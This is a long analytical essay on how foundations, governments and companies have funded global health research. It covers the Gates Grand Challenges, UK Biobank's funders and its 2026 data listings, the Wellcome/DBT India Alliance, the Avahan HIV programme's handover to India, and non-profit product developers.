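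Five years later, Matthews and Ho (2008) argued in *The grand impact of the Gates Foundation* that Grand Challenges had instead shifted the NIH's own priorities towards global health. Their main evidence was that the NIH had put about $1 billion more into global health while its total budget barely grew. If Grand Challenges caused even half of that increase, it redirected as much public money as its three funders had contributed.

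The timing fits, and the mechanism is plausible, since the NIH had promised from the start to look for related work to fund. It also planned to search the applications for proposals that the US government could support on top of the Gates money, according to aidsmap's *Grand Challenges offer opportunities for HIV research funding*.

But a rise in spending after 2003 doesn't show that Gates caused it. The US government had other reasons to spend more on infectious diseases in those years, including the HIV epidemic and the anthrax attacks of 2001. Zerhouni and Fauci had also helped choose the challenges, so some of the NIH's later spending may have followed priorities they already held. The programme probably had some influence on the NIH, but the $1 billion is better treated as an upper limit than an estimate.

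The same problem of separating a donor's influence from an agency's own preferences comes up in studies of Gates grants to the World Health Organization, such as the one in BMJ Group's *World Health Organization’s priorities shaped by its reliance on grants* (2025). The NIH, however, depended much less on outside money. In a lecture reported by the NIH (2013), Bill Gates said that the NIH and the Gates Foundation together supplied about half of all funding for global health research. With only two funders that large, it matters a lot if they come to share blind spots.

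### Technology and health systems

Anne-Emanuelle Birn, a public health researcher at the University of Toronto, criticised the programme in *The Lancet* in 2005 for its "narrowly conceived understanding of health as the product of technical interventions", as VUMC News' *Grand Challenges in Global Health* reported the following year. She wanted political support for public health systems open to everyone, along with better living and working conditions.

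Birn went through the challenges one by one. She granted that a vaccine that needs no refrigeration would help in places without electricity, but noted that supplying electricity would also keep food fresh and let people study after dark. A single crop containing every nutrient, she argued, would do little for people who are malnourished because they can't afford food. She also cited expert estimates that existing measures could prevent two thirds of child deaths.

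Varmus and colleagues had dealt with part of this in advance, writing that the board had discussed clean water and food at length, although neither fitted the definition of a grand challenge. When the foundation announced the grants, Klausner said that researchers would build access into their projects from the start. The teams had written plans for making their inventions practical and available in developing countries.

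Those plans were a reasonable response to the risk of producing a vaccine that poor people could not get, but they did not address Birn's main point that the foundation had misjudged why people were ill. A better defence is that a research programme costing $480 million could not have given half the world clean water, and did not stop anyone else from trying. David McCoy, a public health expert in London and another longstanding critic, said the main harm was "in the opportunity cost", because the programme drew attention away from the barriers that keep people from using existing treatments. That is plausible but hard to measure, since nobody knows what the foundation would otherwise have done with the money.

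The refrigeration challenge turned out badly for a reason that supports the critics. HeraldNet's *After 10 years, few payoffs from Bill Gates' 'Grand Challenges'* (2014) reports that researchers came up with good ideas, but the foundation largely abandoned the effort because Africa's whole vaccine distribution system already relied on refrigerators. Someone who ran vaccine deliveries could have pointed this out in 2003. Gates acknowledged in 2014 that he and his staff hadn't thought enough about what it takes to introduce a new technology where millions of people lack clean water and medical care.

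### What the grants produced

By 2010 the foundation's leaders were openly disappointed with the pace of progress. Yamada said that in the earliest days "we were giving away money as fast as we could" (Mungcal, 2010, *Gates Foundation changes strategy for global health research*). According to KFF, Gates gave the programme an A for drawing attention to the science, but he had expected some projects to be saving lives already and now thought that would take about ten more years.

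By 2014, after $1 billion of spending on the original grants and their successors, no project had yet made a significant contribution to saving lives. The foundation estimated that 20% of the original projects, or about nine, were on track to have some effect outside the laboratory. Gates said he had expected this success rate but had been naive about how long the process would take.

One of his favourites was an Australian-led attempt to control dengue, a mosquito-borne viral disease. The researchers first planned to infect mosquitoes with a bacterium that would kill them before they were old enough to pass on the virus. By 2014 they aimed to use bacteria to block transmission instead. Another project had led to a company working on a probiotic against cholera.

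Gates also credited the programme with bringing more scientists into global health, which few leading researchers had worked on when the programme began. This may have been its most important result, although he did not say how many of them would have entered the field without it.

At the tenth-anniversary meeting, Varmus asked whether the programme had been a success, answered "We don't know", and urged the Gates Foundation to evaluate it critically. *Decade of Innovation* (D'Argenio and Tesfagiorgis 2016) introduces the foundation's later collection of essays, which examined 14 of the 44 projects in depth. Researchers can learn something from the essays about how such work unfolds, but the essays cannot settle whether the programme succeeded, because they leave out 30 projects and the foundation was assessing its own programme.

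### From one programme to many

The foundation had already begun to change the model in 2008, when it started Grand Challenges Explorations. It gave 104 researchers in 22 countries $100,000 each, according to the Gates Foundation's *Grand Challenges Explorations Round 1 Grants Awarded* (2008). The grants cost $10.4 million in total, about as much as one average grant from 2005. Small grants let a funder try many more ideas and lose little on each one that fails, but somebody still has to pay for the expensive later stages of the ones that work.

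Other funders then copied the approach. Canada started its own Grand Challenges programme in 2010, followed by Brazil in 2012, India in 2013 and South Africa in 2014. Tanzania and Malawi joined in 2026. By June of that year, the partners had invested $1.88 billion in more than 4,100 grants to people in 124 countries, according to the Gates Foundation's *Grand Challenges* fact sheet. The average grant was therefore less than $460,000.

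The network is closer to parallel funding than the original programme was. Its members share lessons and work on joint research agendas, but governments, foundations and non-profits pay for separate programmes. A ministry that disagrees with the Gates Foundation's priorities can therefore spend its own money on a different problem.

The US Agency for International Development also adopted the model, under Raj Shah, who had worked at the Gates Foundation. Shah said the agency designed its version to get results quickly. By 2014 the agency estimated that an antiseptic gel for newborns' umbilical cords had saved 5,000 lives in Nepal. Most of the 2005 grants weren't meant to produce cheap products like this gel, which health workers could use straight away.

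The network's members fund their programmes separately, so the agency's closure in 2025 did not reduce a shared pool of money. Any programme that relies on Gates grants will still need other funding after 2045.

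## UK Biobank and its public, charitable and industry funders

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health data and biological samples from about 500,000 British volunteers and lets approved researchers around the world study them. Wellcome and the MRC have been its main funders from the start. Drug companies have paid for much of its genetic data, and in return they could use that data for some months before anyone else.

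The volunteers were aged 40 to 69 and joined between 2006 and 2010. Each visited an assessment centre, answered questions about health and habits, gave samples and allowed researchers to follow their medical records from then on. When some later develop dementia, for example, researchers can compare the blood they gave years earlier with blood from volunteers who stayed well.

### How the funders set it up

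Wellcome and the MRC backed the idea in principle in 1999, according to The Scientist's *Tissue + Manchester = UK Biobank*, but settling the details took years. In September 2003 a health minister told Parliament that each would contribute up to £28 million and the Department of Health £5 million (Hansard, 2003). Of this £61 million, £33 million (54%) would come from government. The Scottish Executive offered another £0.5 million, and UK Biobank's *Our funding* lists a development agency for north-west England among the founders.

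The funders set up a separate charitable company to run the project. Its board answers to its members, the MRC and Wellcome, whose role is roughly that of shareholders in a business. UK Biobank (2026) lists five funders with representatives on the board: Wellcome, the MRC, Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and the National Institute for Health and Care Research, a government funder.

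Researchers apply to use UK Biobank's data, but it doesn't give research grants, so they find their own funding from charities, universities or companies. Each project must be health research in the public interest, and the same rules apply to British and foreign applicants, whether academic or commercial.

The funders' power therefore comes mostly from influencing what UK Biobank measures, since nobody can use its data to study a protein it never recorded. Its accounts show that unrestricted funds pay for giving researchers access, while earmarked money pays for additions to the data (UK Biobank, 2021). So anyone willing to pay for a new measurement has a good deal of say over what UK Biobank measures next, even without a seat on the board.

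### The early criticism

Pharmafile's *World's biggest DNA project launched* reported that, when recruitment began, critics feared the project lacked focus and the money could do more good elsewhere. The design can look wasteful because researchers must wait for volunteers to fall ill. A disease that strikes one person in 1,000 each year would produce only 500 cases a year among 500,000 volunteers, so 5,000 cases would take a decade. A study that recruits people who are already ill has its cases at once and costs far less.

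Illness and treatment change a patient's blood, and patients often misremember how they lived before they fell ill. UK Biobank avoids both problems, and researchers can study hundreds of diseases in the same volunteers.

The funders had to wait until 2012, 13 years after the approval in principle, for UK Biobank to open to researchers. At first an applicant had to name a specific question and received only the data needed to answer it. After genetic data arrived in 2016 and 2017, UK Biobank also allowed exploratory studies, which made the lack of focus something of an advantage.

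UK Biobank says that more than 20,000 scientists have had approval to use its data. That is good evidence that researchers find the data useful, although it can't show what the same money would have done elsewhere. UK Biobank puts its core funding so far at over £180 million, about three times the figure the minister gave in 2003.

### Exomes and the companies' head start

Reading the DNA of half a million people cost far more than the founders had provided. UK Biobank got companies to pay for measurements by giving them exclusive access to the results for a fixed period, after which every approved researcher can use them. The big sequencing centres had not been allowed this kind of head start under the Bermuda Principles.

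Regeneron, an American drug company, and GSK, a British one, began with the exomes of 50,000 volunteers. The exome is the small part of the genome that carries the instructions for making proteins. Other researchers gained access to the data in March 2019, after what Regeneron (2019) called a "brief exclusive research period".

Regeneron then led a consortium that sequenced the rest. Its other members were AbbVie, Alnylam, AstraZeneca, Biogen, Bristol Myers Squibb, Pfizer and Takeda. The work cost the companies "many millions" of US dollars, according to UK Biobank (2024). UK Biobank released the results in batches, again after a brief exclusive period, until its database held exomes from over 470,000 participants.

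AbbVie, Biogen and Pfizer used their early access to the first 300,000 exomes to link rare gene variants to diseases, and posted a manuscript before other researchers could see the data. UK Biobank asked them to withdraw it until the data opened in September 2021, as it explained in *Availability of exome sequence data*. The companies agreed, though their summary results stayed online. UK Biobank was right to ask, because nobody outside the consortium could have checked the paper against the data before then.

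### Whole genomes, from blood sample to open data

The MRC paid £30 million for a pilot that sequenced the whole genomes of 50,000 volunteers. Sequencing the remaining 450,000 cost £200 million. UK Biobank lists £50 million each from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and Wellcome, and £100 million from Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson, which paid £25 million each. In return, the four companies had the data to themselves for nine months, according to UKRI's *World's largest genetic project unveils incredible new data*.

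The Wellcome Sanger Institute sequenced about half of the genomes, and deCODE Genetics, which belongs to Amgen, sequenced the others. Some of the funding from Wellcome and Amgen therefore went to their own laboratories.

The table follows a volunteer who gave blood in 2008 and whose genome was among the last to be sequenced. The sequencing dates come from the Wellcome Sanger Institute.

| Date | Step |
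|---|---|
| 2008 | The volunteer gives blood, which goes into a freezer |
| September 2019 | The laboratories start on the 450,000 genomes |
| Late 2021 | They finish, after 27 months |
| About February 2023 | The four companies get the data, if their nine months ran right up to the release |
| November 2023 | All approved researchers get the data |

UK Biobank had expected to release the last 300,000 genomes in early 2023 but did so later. Even so, the companies had exclusive access for nine months out of about 15 years.

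Each genome cost about £444. At that price, the £100 million from Wellcome and the government would have paid for only 225,000 of the 450,000 genomes without the companies. The companies together paid £100 million for nine months of exclusive access to the data, or about £11 million a month.

Wellcome and the government could also have waited for sequencing to get cheaper. The price had already fallen by about a quarter from the pilot's £600 a genome, but it would probably have taken much longer than nine months to halve, and researchers would have had no data in the meantime. On these figures, the public side seems to have got a good deal.

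It also kept control of the resource. In a pooled fund, partners who supplied half the money would expect about half the votes. UK Biobank doesn't list the four companies among the funders with representatives on its board, and after the nine months they had no better access than a university. But they kept whatever they had learned by then, such as a promising drug target, and nine months is long enough to apply for a patent on it.

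### Proteins

The amounts of proteins in a person's blood change with age and illness, so measuring them can reveal things that genes don't. Drug companies are paying for the Pharma Proteomics Project, which covers 600,000 samples according to Ultima Genomics (2026), the maker of its sequencing machines. UK Biobank has fewer volunteers than that, so the project must include second samples from some of them.

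The Michael J. Fox Foundation, Alzheimer's Research UK and LifeArc are funding a smaller study of proteins linked to brain disease. It covers 80,000 samples and should be complete by the end of 2027, according to Alamar Biosciences (2026), whose technology the study uses. These charities want treatments for Parkinson's disease and dementia, whoever develops them, so they have little use for a head start of their own.

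In October 2026 Ultima also announced a study of immune cells in 80,000 samples, which UK Biobank will carry out with the company IMU Biosciences. Ultima said that approved researchers would get the results "over time", which is a much weaker promise than nine months. A funder that accepts exclusive access should insist on a date by which other researchers will get the results.

### Insurers, fringe researchers and stray files

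The volunteers consented to commercial use of their data for health research, but many may have had drug companies in mind rather than insurers, who have an interest in predicting who will fall ill. After press reports that insurance companies had used the resource, 31 people withdrew from the study. Reports about its use by researchers in China led another 166 to leave.

The Guardian also reported that a fringe group had obtained the data. UK Biobank replied in *A message to our participants* that nobody could take the group's statements as fact, because someone in the group had claimed to have the data while still trying to get it.

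Ordinary scientists caused a more serious problem. Until 2024, approved researchers could download the data, without names or addresses, to their own computers. Many journals require authors to publish the code behind their results, and some researchers accidentally uploaded volunteers' records along with it. Between July and December 2025, UK Biobank sent about 80 legal requests to remove such files from GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Interia's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne*.

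One of the files held hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* described how a reporter, with a volunteer's consent, found that person's records using only their month and year of birth and the details of a major operation. UK Biobank said it knew of nobody whom outsiders had identified without the person's help. This is somewhat reassuring, but anyone who identified a person secretly would have no reason to tell UK Biobank. The charity introduced daily scans for stray files and suspended a major US university.

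### The listings of April 2026

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank found three listings. According to Murray's (2026) *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, at least one appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

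UK Biobank traced the listings to Chinese hospitals with approved projects. The lead researchers at two of the hospitals said that people who weren't registered on the projects had used colleagues' accounts to export the data. UK Biobank could not check this independently.

Since 2024, nearly all new projects had been confined to an online platform where researchers could analyse the data but not download it. They could still export their results, and no person or program checked whether a file labelled as results contained volunteers' records. A month before the listings came to light, *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, described the platform as running "seemingly without output checking".

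UK Biobank also knew about the gap. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it could check what researchers took out. It was already developing an automated system to do this. Yet it left hospital diagnoses and other health data on the platform in the meantime, and it is hard to see why those needed less protection.

The funders had some part in this too. They wanted the data to be widely used, and in 2019 senior figures from the MRC and Wellcome attended a meeting in Beijing to encourage Chinese researchers to apply. Wellcome helped pay for the automated checks from 2024, but by then UK Biobank had been sending out data for 12 years. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download it before the rules changed, and about 700 have failed to confirm that they deleted it.

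### Who took charge

UK Biobank told ministers about the listings on 20 April and its full board, where the funders sit, a day later. It closed the platform on 23 April. Murray, a technology minister, told the Commons that the government had asked for the pause. The charity is formally independent of government, as Murray also said, but it could hardly have refused, because the government was a founding funder and the health service supplies medical records.

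UK Biobank told researchers that it expected to reopen its research platform in early May. According to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*, some researchers missed thesis and conference deadlines, and the platform was still closed around the start of November. Later that month, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the platform would reopen in phases, with stricter vetting of researchers and their institutions.

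The board accepted all nine recommendations of an oversight committee, including an outside security review and a check on every export. The committee was frank about the failures, but it wasn't independent. Its chair already led UK Biobank's audit and risk committee, and its secretary was the charity's general counsel, an executive whom the committee also interviewed. The committee hired an outside risk expert, who found that UK Biobank might never have noticed the listings without the tip.

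Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that researchers need oversight for as long as they hold the data, not only vetting before they get access. The Chinese cases support this, since the hospitals had passed the vetting but the people who reportedly took the data had never gone through it.

By 22 May, 158 volunteers had confirmed that they were withdrawing because of the listings, about one in 2,700 of the participants UK Biobank could still contact. Another 109 were undecided. The study can easily survive losses on that scale. A new study may suffer more, because people who distrust it can decline to join.

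### The money now

UK Biobank's core funders have committed money until 2029. Newer donors have mostly paid for particular additions. According to UK Biobank, for instance, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's philanthropic organisation, joined the MRC and the biotechnology company Calico in 2022 in a £30 million project to scan 60,000 volunteers a second time.

Security is harder to fund in this way because it produces no new data for a donor to point to. UK Biobank estimates that checking every export by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and in 2021 it had just over 180 staff in total. The automated system should need far fewer people, but UK Biobank doesn't expect to have it until early 2027.

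## The India Alliance and the handover of the Avahan HIV programme

The charities and public bodies that founded UK Biobank were all British, but in India, Wellcome and the Gates Foundation had to work with a foreign government, and they took very different approaches. Wellcome and India's Department of Biotechnology (DBT) jointly set up the India Alliance, a fellowship fund, in 2008, and both still fund it. The Gates Foundation started its own HIV prevention programme, Avahan, in 2003, ran it outside the government's system for six years, and then handed it over to the government in stages between 2009 and 2013.

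### A trust with two funders

The India Alliance is a charitable trust registered in India. According to the Alliance, it began in September 2008 as a £160 million programme, with each partner paying half. Members of its board of trustees and its strategic advisory council attended the launch of its third phase in July 2026, as Daily Excelsior's *Dr Jitendra launches Rs 1,500 cr ‘Biomedical Career Programme’* reported.

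Most of the Alliance's procedures came from Wellcome, which trained the first grants staff from January to July 2009, before they opened an office in Hyderabad. The office started with an adapted version of Wellcome's grants software and needed constant technical help from Wellcome to run it. By early 2012 it had moved everything to its own system, according to Khoj Studios' *Wellcome Trust / DBT India Alliance*, a profile on an arts organisation's website. When the Alliance made its first awards, it realised that most Indian institutions had no formal policies on scientific misconduct or conflicts of interest, so it began helping its fellows' institutions write them.

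Wellcome therefore had more influence over how the Alliance worked than one would expect from its half of the funding. But an Indian organisation with its own staff and software now owns the procedures, and could presumably keep using them without Wellcome.

### How the Alliance chooses fellows

A fellowship lasts five years and pays the scientist's salary and research costs. In 2019 the limit for laboratory scientists ranged from 17 million rupees (about €216,000) for early-career fellows to 45 million (€573,000) for senior ones, according to the India Alliance's *IA Outreach Germany* (2019), a presentation to scientists in Göttingen. Early-career fellows could spend up to two years away from their host institution, and a fellow who took a maternity break could get an extra year with full funding.

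Applicants first send a letter of intent and a CV. The Alliance's staff read these and invite some applicants to submit a full proposal, which goes to scientists outside India for review. Shahid Jameel, then the Alliance's chief executive, explained this choice to DORA (2018), an initiative to improve how institutions assess research. He said India had plenty of good reviewers, but its scientific community was small enough that a reviewer could easily end up judging a colleague or a colleague's student. After the reviews, the Alliance shortlists applicants remotely and interviews those on the shortlist.

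Between January 2023 and March 2024, 298 people applied for fellowships. According to figures from the Department of Biotechnology, the Alliance shortlisted 77 of them for interview and chose 42, or 14% of applicants. Over half of those shortlisted won fellowships, so the shortlisting was more selective than the interviews. Committee members and outside experts review each fellow's progress around the middle of the award and again near the end.

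Foreign reviewers reduce favouritism, but they are less likely to know which health problems matter most in India. This is a bigger drawback for the Alliance's newer grants to teams working on Indian health problems than for its fellowships, which reward promising scientists.

### From equal shares to two to one

Wellcome and DBT contributed equally in the first phase. When the Indian cabinet extended the programme in 2019, DBT agreed to pay twice as much as Wellcome, and the partners kept that ratio in the third phase. The figures for the later phases come from *Cabinet approves extension of Biomedical Research Career Programme* (BioSpectrum India, 2019) and *Cabinet approves Phase III of Biomedical Research Career Programme (BRCP)* on PMINDIA, the prime minister's website.

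| Phase | Financial years | DBT | Wellcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2008/09 to 2018/19 | £80 million | £80 million | 1:1 |
| 2 | 2019/20 to 2023/24 | 728 crore rupees | 364 crore rupees | 2:1 |
| 3 | 2025/26 to 2030/31 | 1,000 crore rupees | 500 crore rupees | 2:1 |

The third phase's total is much larger than the second's partly because it covers six years of new awards instead of five. Its annual funding is 250 crore, 14% more than the second phase's figure of about 218 crore, but Indian prices almost certainly rose by more than that between the two approvals.

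The ratio also affects how much the fund loses when either partner cuts its contribution. If both hold strictly to two to one, the fund loses 30 crore when Wellcome cuts 10, because DBT cuts 20, but only 15 crore when DBT cuts 10, because Wellcome cuts 5. Under equal matching, a cut of 10 crore by either partner would have cost the fund 20. So although Wellcome now pays only a third, each rupee it threatens to withdraw puts more of the fund's money at risk than before. This is true only if DBT would cut its own share in response. If DBT would pay its 1,000 crore anyway, Wellcome's exit would cost the fund a third of its money.

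As India's share grew, the Alliance's purpose changed. It first funded good scientists in any area of biomedical research. The second phase added team grants for "an important health challenge for India" and centres for clinical research. For the third phase, the government's aims include matching national priorities, reaching smaller cities and bringing 25% to 30% of the collaborative projects close to the stage where a technology works in the laboratory.

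Wellcome may have wanted the same changes as DBT, so DBT's extra money may not have bought it control of the agenda. Wellcome's director of science, Mike Turner, welcomed the new grants when Wellcome announced the extension, and the fellowships continue alongside them.

### Waiting for the cabinet

Wellcome can commit its own money when its governors agree, but the Alliance also needs approval from the Indian cabinet. The cabinet approved the second phase only days before it was due to start in April 2019. That phase was approved to run to March 2024, and the cabinet did not approve the third until 1 October 2025. Neither phase's approved dates cover the financial year from April 2024 to March 2025.

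The third approval gives fellows some protection because it allows payments until 2037/38 on awards made by 2030/31. A scientist who wins a five-year fellowship in 2030/31 therefore has cabinet backing for all five years, though DBT will still need money in each annual budget to make the payments.

Late payment is another risk. The Wire's *Top researchers face funding delays, lack of clarity on new payment system* reported that scientists with grants from DBT and the Department of Science and Technology were waiting for their annual money, and that some project staff had gone unpaid for up to three months. One cause was a new system that credited certain leading institutes only after they had spent the money. The report did not cover the Alliance's fellowships. As a separate trust with a second funder, the Alliance can probably cover a short delay, but DBT now provides two thirds of its funding.

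### What became of the fellows

The Alliance aimed partly to attract scientists to India and keep them there. By June 2019 it had made 351 awards, and 35 of 42 former fellows (83%) lived in India. Of 131 current fellows, only five planned to move abroad, though 28% hadn't decided. The fellows' laboratories had trained over 1,300 people, and a quarter of the awards had gone to institutions less than ten years old.

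These are good figures, but they don't show how many fellows would have stayed without the money. The Alliance's claim that its research gets more citations than other Indian biomedical work has a similar problem. The Alliance selects the most promising scientists it can find, and they would probably have been cited more than average anyway. Its presentation also describes the citation finding as an external assessment, although the analysts worked for Wellcome.

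A better test would compare fellows with people who narrowly failed at the interview. The two groups should be fairly similar when they apply, so later differences in their careers would be better evidence of the fellowship's effect. The Alliance had more than 30 unsuccessful interviewees in a little over a year, so it should have enough for this comparison by now.

### What Avahan was

Avahan worked with people at high risk of HIV in six states: Andhra Pradesh, Karnataka, Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Manipur and Nagaland. Its roughly 200 local projects reached about 200,000 female sex workers, 80,000 men who have sex with men and transgender people, and 20,000 people who injected drugs. These figures come from an evaluation of the handover, *Transitioning a Large Scale HIV/AIDS Prevention Program to Local Stakeholders* (Bennett, Singh and colleagues, 2015).

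Each project employed peer educators, often from the groups it served, to give advice and distribute condoms. The projects also treated sexually transmitted infections, organised community groups and responded when clients suffered violence or harassment. According to *Management practices to support donor transition*, the projects trained health workers and the police to treat clients better.

The Gates Foundation paid a large non-profit organisation in each state to supervise the local groups that ran the projects. This parallel system let Avahan grow quickly, but the projects would lose both their money and their managers if the foundation left.

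The government was already doing the same kind of work on a larger scale, with about 1,200 projects for high-risk groups by 2009. Avahan's staff used what they had learned in their own programme to help write the detailed norms and guidelines for the government's national programme. The foundation therefore influenced how the government ran many projects that the foundation did not fund.

### Three rounds of handover

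*From me to HIV*, a case study of how communities experienced the handover, says that the foundation intended from the start to pass the projects to the government. Many partnerships begin without a planned end date, which makes it easy to put off deciding who will pay later. Avahan's advisers and partners were discussing this by 2005, and the foundation and the government signed an agreement in 2006. A second agreement, in 2009, set a timetable and assigned responsibilities.

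The same local groups continued to run most of the projects, but their contracts moved from Avahan to the government. State AIDS agencies took over supervision from the non-profits, and the national AIDS agency took over the funding. The transfer took place in three rounds.

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of projects transferred | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Start of preparations | 1 to 3 months before | 6 months before, on average | 9 months before, on average |
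| Projects whose field staff had transition training | Not surveyed | 15% | 60% |
| Reserves of supplies or money | Not planned | In two states | For every project |
| Managers who said it went smoothly | Not surveyed | 79% | 93% |

The first round of the handover went badly. The planners had concentrated on budgets and staffing and hadn't foreseen that government money and supplies would arrive late. Projects were due to move to the government in April 2009, but many didn't get a government contract until months later and ran short of cash and condoms. Some peer educators didn't know about the handover. In one state, the AIDS agency told Avahan's supervising organisation to stop working with the projects it had just transferred, so the projects lost their old support before the new arrangements were working.

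These problems affected only about 20 of the 200 projects, because the foundation started with a small round of transfers in 2009. It then had two years to fix the problems before the next round. It appointed transition managers, built up reserves and got agreement in advance that the supervising organisations could keep helping after the transfer.

### Fitting the government's budget

Before each transfer, projects adjusted their costs to what the government would pay. A hypothetical project that spends 100 rupees a month on each client, when government norms allow 70, would have to cut 30 rupees per client before it moves. The foundation would then still be there to help if the cuts caused problems.

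Many projects cut salaries, and some cut staff. They also spent less on training, travel, outreach and offices. Some supervising organisations persuaded the state agencies to be flexible about pay. The government also required higher literacy for certain jobs, which drove out some of the people Avahan had recruited from the communities it served.

Before the handover, Avahan's projects ran their own clinics or hired private ones, which often treated general illnesses too. Afterwards, clients went to government clinics, mainly for HIV tests and a standard treatment for sexually transmitted infections.

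The foundation paid for much of the transition. It funded support units to help national and state agencies manage the projects, and set aside money to prepare for each handover. After each handover, the supervising organisations kept helping the projects for 12 months, mostly with community groups. The foundation then gave those groups limited support for three more years, including help with raising their own funds.

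Its staff published their own account of the handover in 2013, with Sema Sgaier as lead author. They drew similar lessons, such as the need for dedicated transition money, a team based in the country and enough time to learn between rounds.

### What survived and what shrank

Bennett and colleagues surveyed 80 projects in the four southern states just before transfer and went back to 70 of them about a year later. Condom distribution and the share of clients whom peer educators contacted each month held up for at least six months after transfer. Managers who noticed a change in the supervision of peer educators overwhelmingly thought it had improved.

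Managers were much less happy about money. Budgets fell in 63% of projects, and more than half had cash-flow problems at some point. About 30% ran out of condoms or medicines within a few months. Most managers also found the government less flexible than Avahan, for example about moving money between budget lines.

Most managers who saw changes in community work called them improvements, but clients in focus groups said that the projects had become narrowly medical, and many resented the emphasis on testing. Removing the small sums for tea and refreshments at meetings hurt morale out of all proportion to the savings. Men who have sex with men and transgender people seem to have lost the most, partly because government clinics had become more welcoming to female sex workers than to them. The clients' account of community work deserves at least as much weight as the managers', because the managers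 now depended on the government for their contracts.

Bennett and colleagues describe their evaluation as independent, but one of its authors worked for the government's AIDS department, and Bennett co-wrote the foundation's 2013 account. They are open about other weaknesses. The government gave the evaluation limited support, so they couldn't compare Avahan's projects with the government's other ones. Without that comparison, they can't prove that better preparation made the later rounds smoother, since the agencies also had more practice by then.

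### Whether Avahan was too expensive to hand over

In most places, Avahan had been spending more than the government's norms allowed. Critics could therefore object that the foundation had built a programme the state could not afford, and that any success it had is little evidence of how well the cheaper version that replaced it would work.

Some evidence suggests that Avahan's original version worked. *Evaluating AVAHAN's design, implementation and impact* refers to growing evidence that the programme contributed significantly to the decline of HIV in India and to less violence against women. But Dandona and Benotsch (2011), in *Evaluation of the Avahan HIV prevention initiative in India*, stress that it complemented a much larger national effort, which makes their effects hard to separate. All this evidence also predates the handover of most of the projects.

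The main reply to the objection is that the basic services survived the cuts. If peer educators reached as many people on a smaller budget, some of the earlier spending was unnecessary for that purpose. Avahan also had to set up projects in more than 600 towns very quickly, whereas the government took over projects that already had clients and staff. Avahan was also evaluated so heavily that *Evaluating AVAHAN’s design, implementation and impact* raised the question of whether the evaluation was still in proportion to the work itself.

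The reply is convincing for condoms and peer education, at least in the short term. It is weaker for HIV infections, which the handover study didn't measure, and it fails for community groups, which suffered most from the transfer. The foundation accepted this when it added years of support for them beyond its original plan. If those groups helped clients to insist on condoms or report violence, the damage might take longer than six months to appear.

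Wellcome avoided this problem in the India Alliance because DBT paid half from the start, so the partners never designed fellowships that only a foundation would fund. But Wellcome has also stayed much longer. Under its current commitment, it could still be paying for Alliance awards nearly 30 years after the launch, whereas the Gates Foundation had handed over its HIV projects within ten years.

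Both foundations were also lucky to have the Indian government as a partner. India's AIDS programme had promised to quadruple government funding just as Avahan needed a successor, and the government provided the money. Bennett and colleagues warn that a handover like this may not work in countries where the government is less committed, has less money or is less able to run the projects.

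## Non-profit product developers for malaria, neglected diseases and HIV

Avahan's projects mostly gave people condoms and treatments that already existed. Many diseases of poor countries have no good drug or vaccine, and foundations and governments have paid non-profits to develop them. These non-profits, called product development partnerships (PDPs), work with companies and universities.

Three well-known product development partnerships have very different donors. The International AIDS Vaccine Initiative (IAVI), founded in 1996, got nearly half its money from the US government until 2025. Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV), founded in 1999, has relied heavily on the Gates Foundation. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), founded in 2003, caps each donor's share at a quarter of its budget.

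### Why companies and governments left a gap

A company has to recover the cost of developing a drug by selling it. Most people with sleeping sickness live in rural Africa and can pay very little, so a company could cure all of them and still lose money. According to DNDi, companies very rarely research such diseases unless a PDP starts the work with public and charitable money.

Public research agencies had a different weakness. They paid universities to study parasites and viruses, but they seldom took a promising compound through safety tests, large trials and a regulator's review. This problem continued after PDPs appeared. In 2012 Bernard Pécoul, who then ran DNDi, complained that public money was shifting towards basic research and away from late-stage development. DNDi stood to gain from more funding for development, but patients do need someone to turn discoveries into treatments.

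Funders spent $4.17 billion on research into neglected diseases in 2023, nearly $650 million less than at the 2018 peak, according to *Smart Decisions* (2025), Impact Global Health's report on the annual G-FINDER survey of funders. Governments supplied 63% of the 2023 total, their lowest share on record, and the Gates Foundation supplied 83% of the philanthropic money, according to the Global Schistosomiasis Alliance's summary of the survey, also titled *Smart Decisions*. So a product development partnership (PDP) that Gates turns down can still apply to governments, but all other philanthropic funders combined spend only about a fifth as much as Gates.

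### Betting on several candidates

Most drug candidates fail, so a product development partnership (PDP) funds several at once and stops the weak ones early. Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of passing a safety trial, then a 40% chance of passing a small trial in patients, and then a 50% chance of passing a large final trial. Its overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%.

Suppose also that the three trials cost $5 million, $15 million and $40 million. Running all three would cost $60 million per candidate. A PDP that stops at the first failure runs the first trial for every candidate, the second for half of them and the third for one in five. This costs an average of $20.5 million per candidate, so the PDP can test almost three times as many candidates for the same money.

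The benefit of a larger portfolio depends on whether the candidates fail for separate reasons. In the last column of the table, we assume that they all rely on one scientific idea, which has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each candidate has a 20% chance of success, so a single candidate's overall chance is still 10%.

| Candidates | Average total cost | Chance of at least one success, separate ideas | Chance of at least one success, one shared idea |
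|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.5 million | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | $82 million | 34% | 30% |
| 8 | $164 million | 57% | 42% |
| 16 | $328 million | 81% | 49% |

If all the projects share the same idea, no amount of money can raise the chance of success above 50%. This is a concern for HIV vaccines because researchers have largely settled on one approach.

Stopping a candidate can be painful for the people who have worked on it for years, so it helps to involve outsiders. DNDi's board, for example, gets recommendations from an independent committee of scientists.

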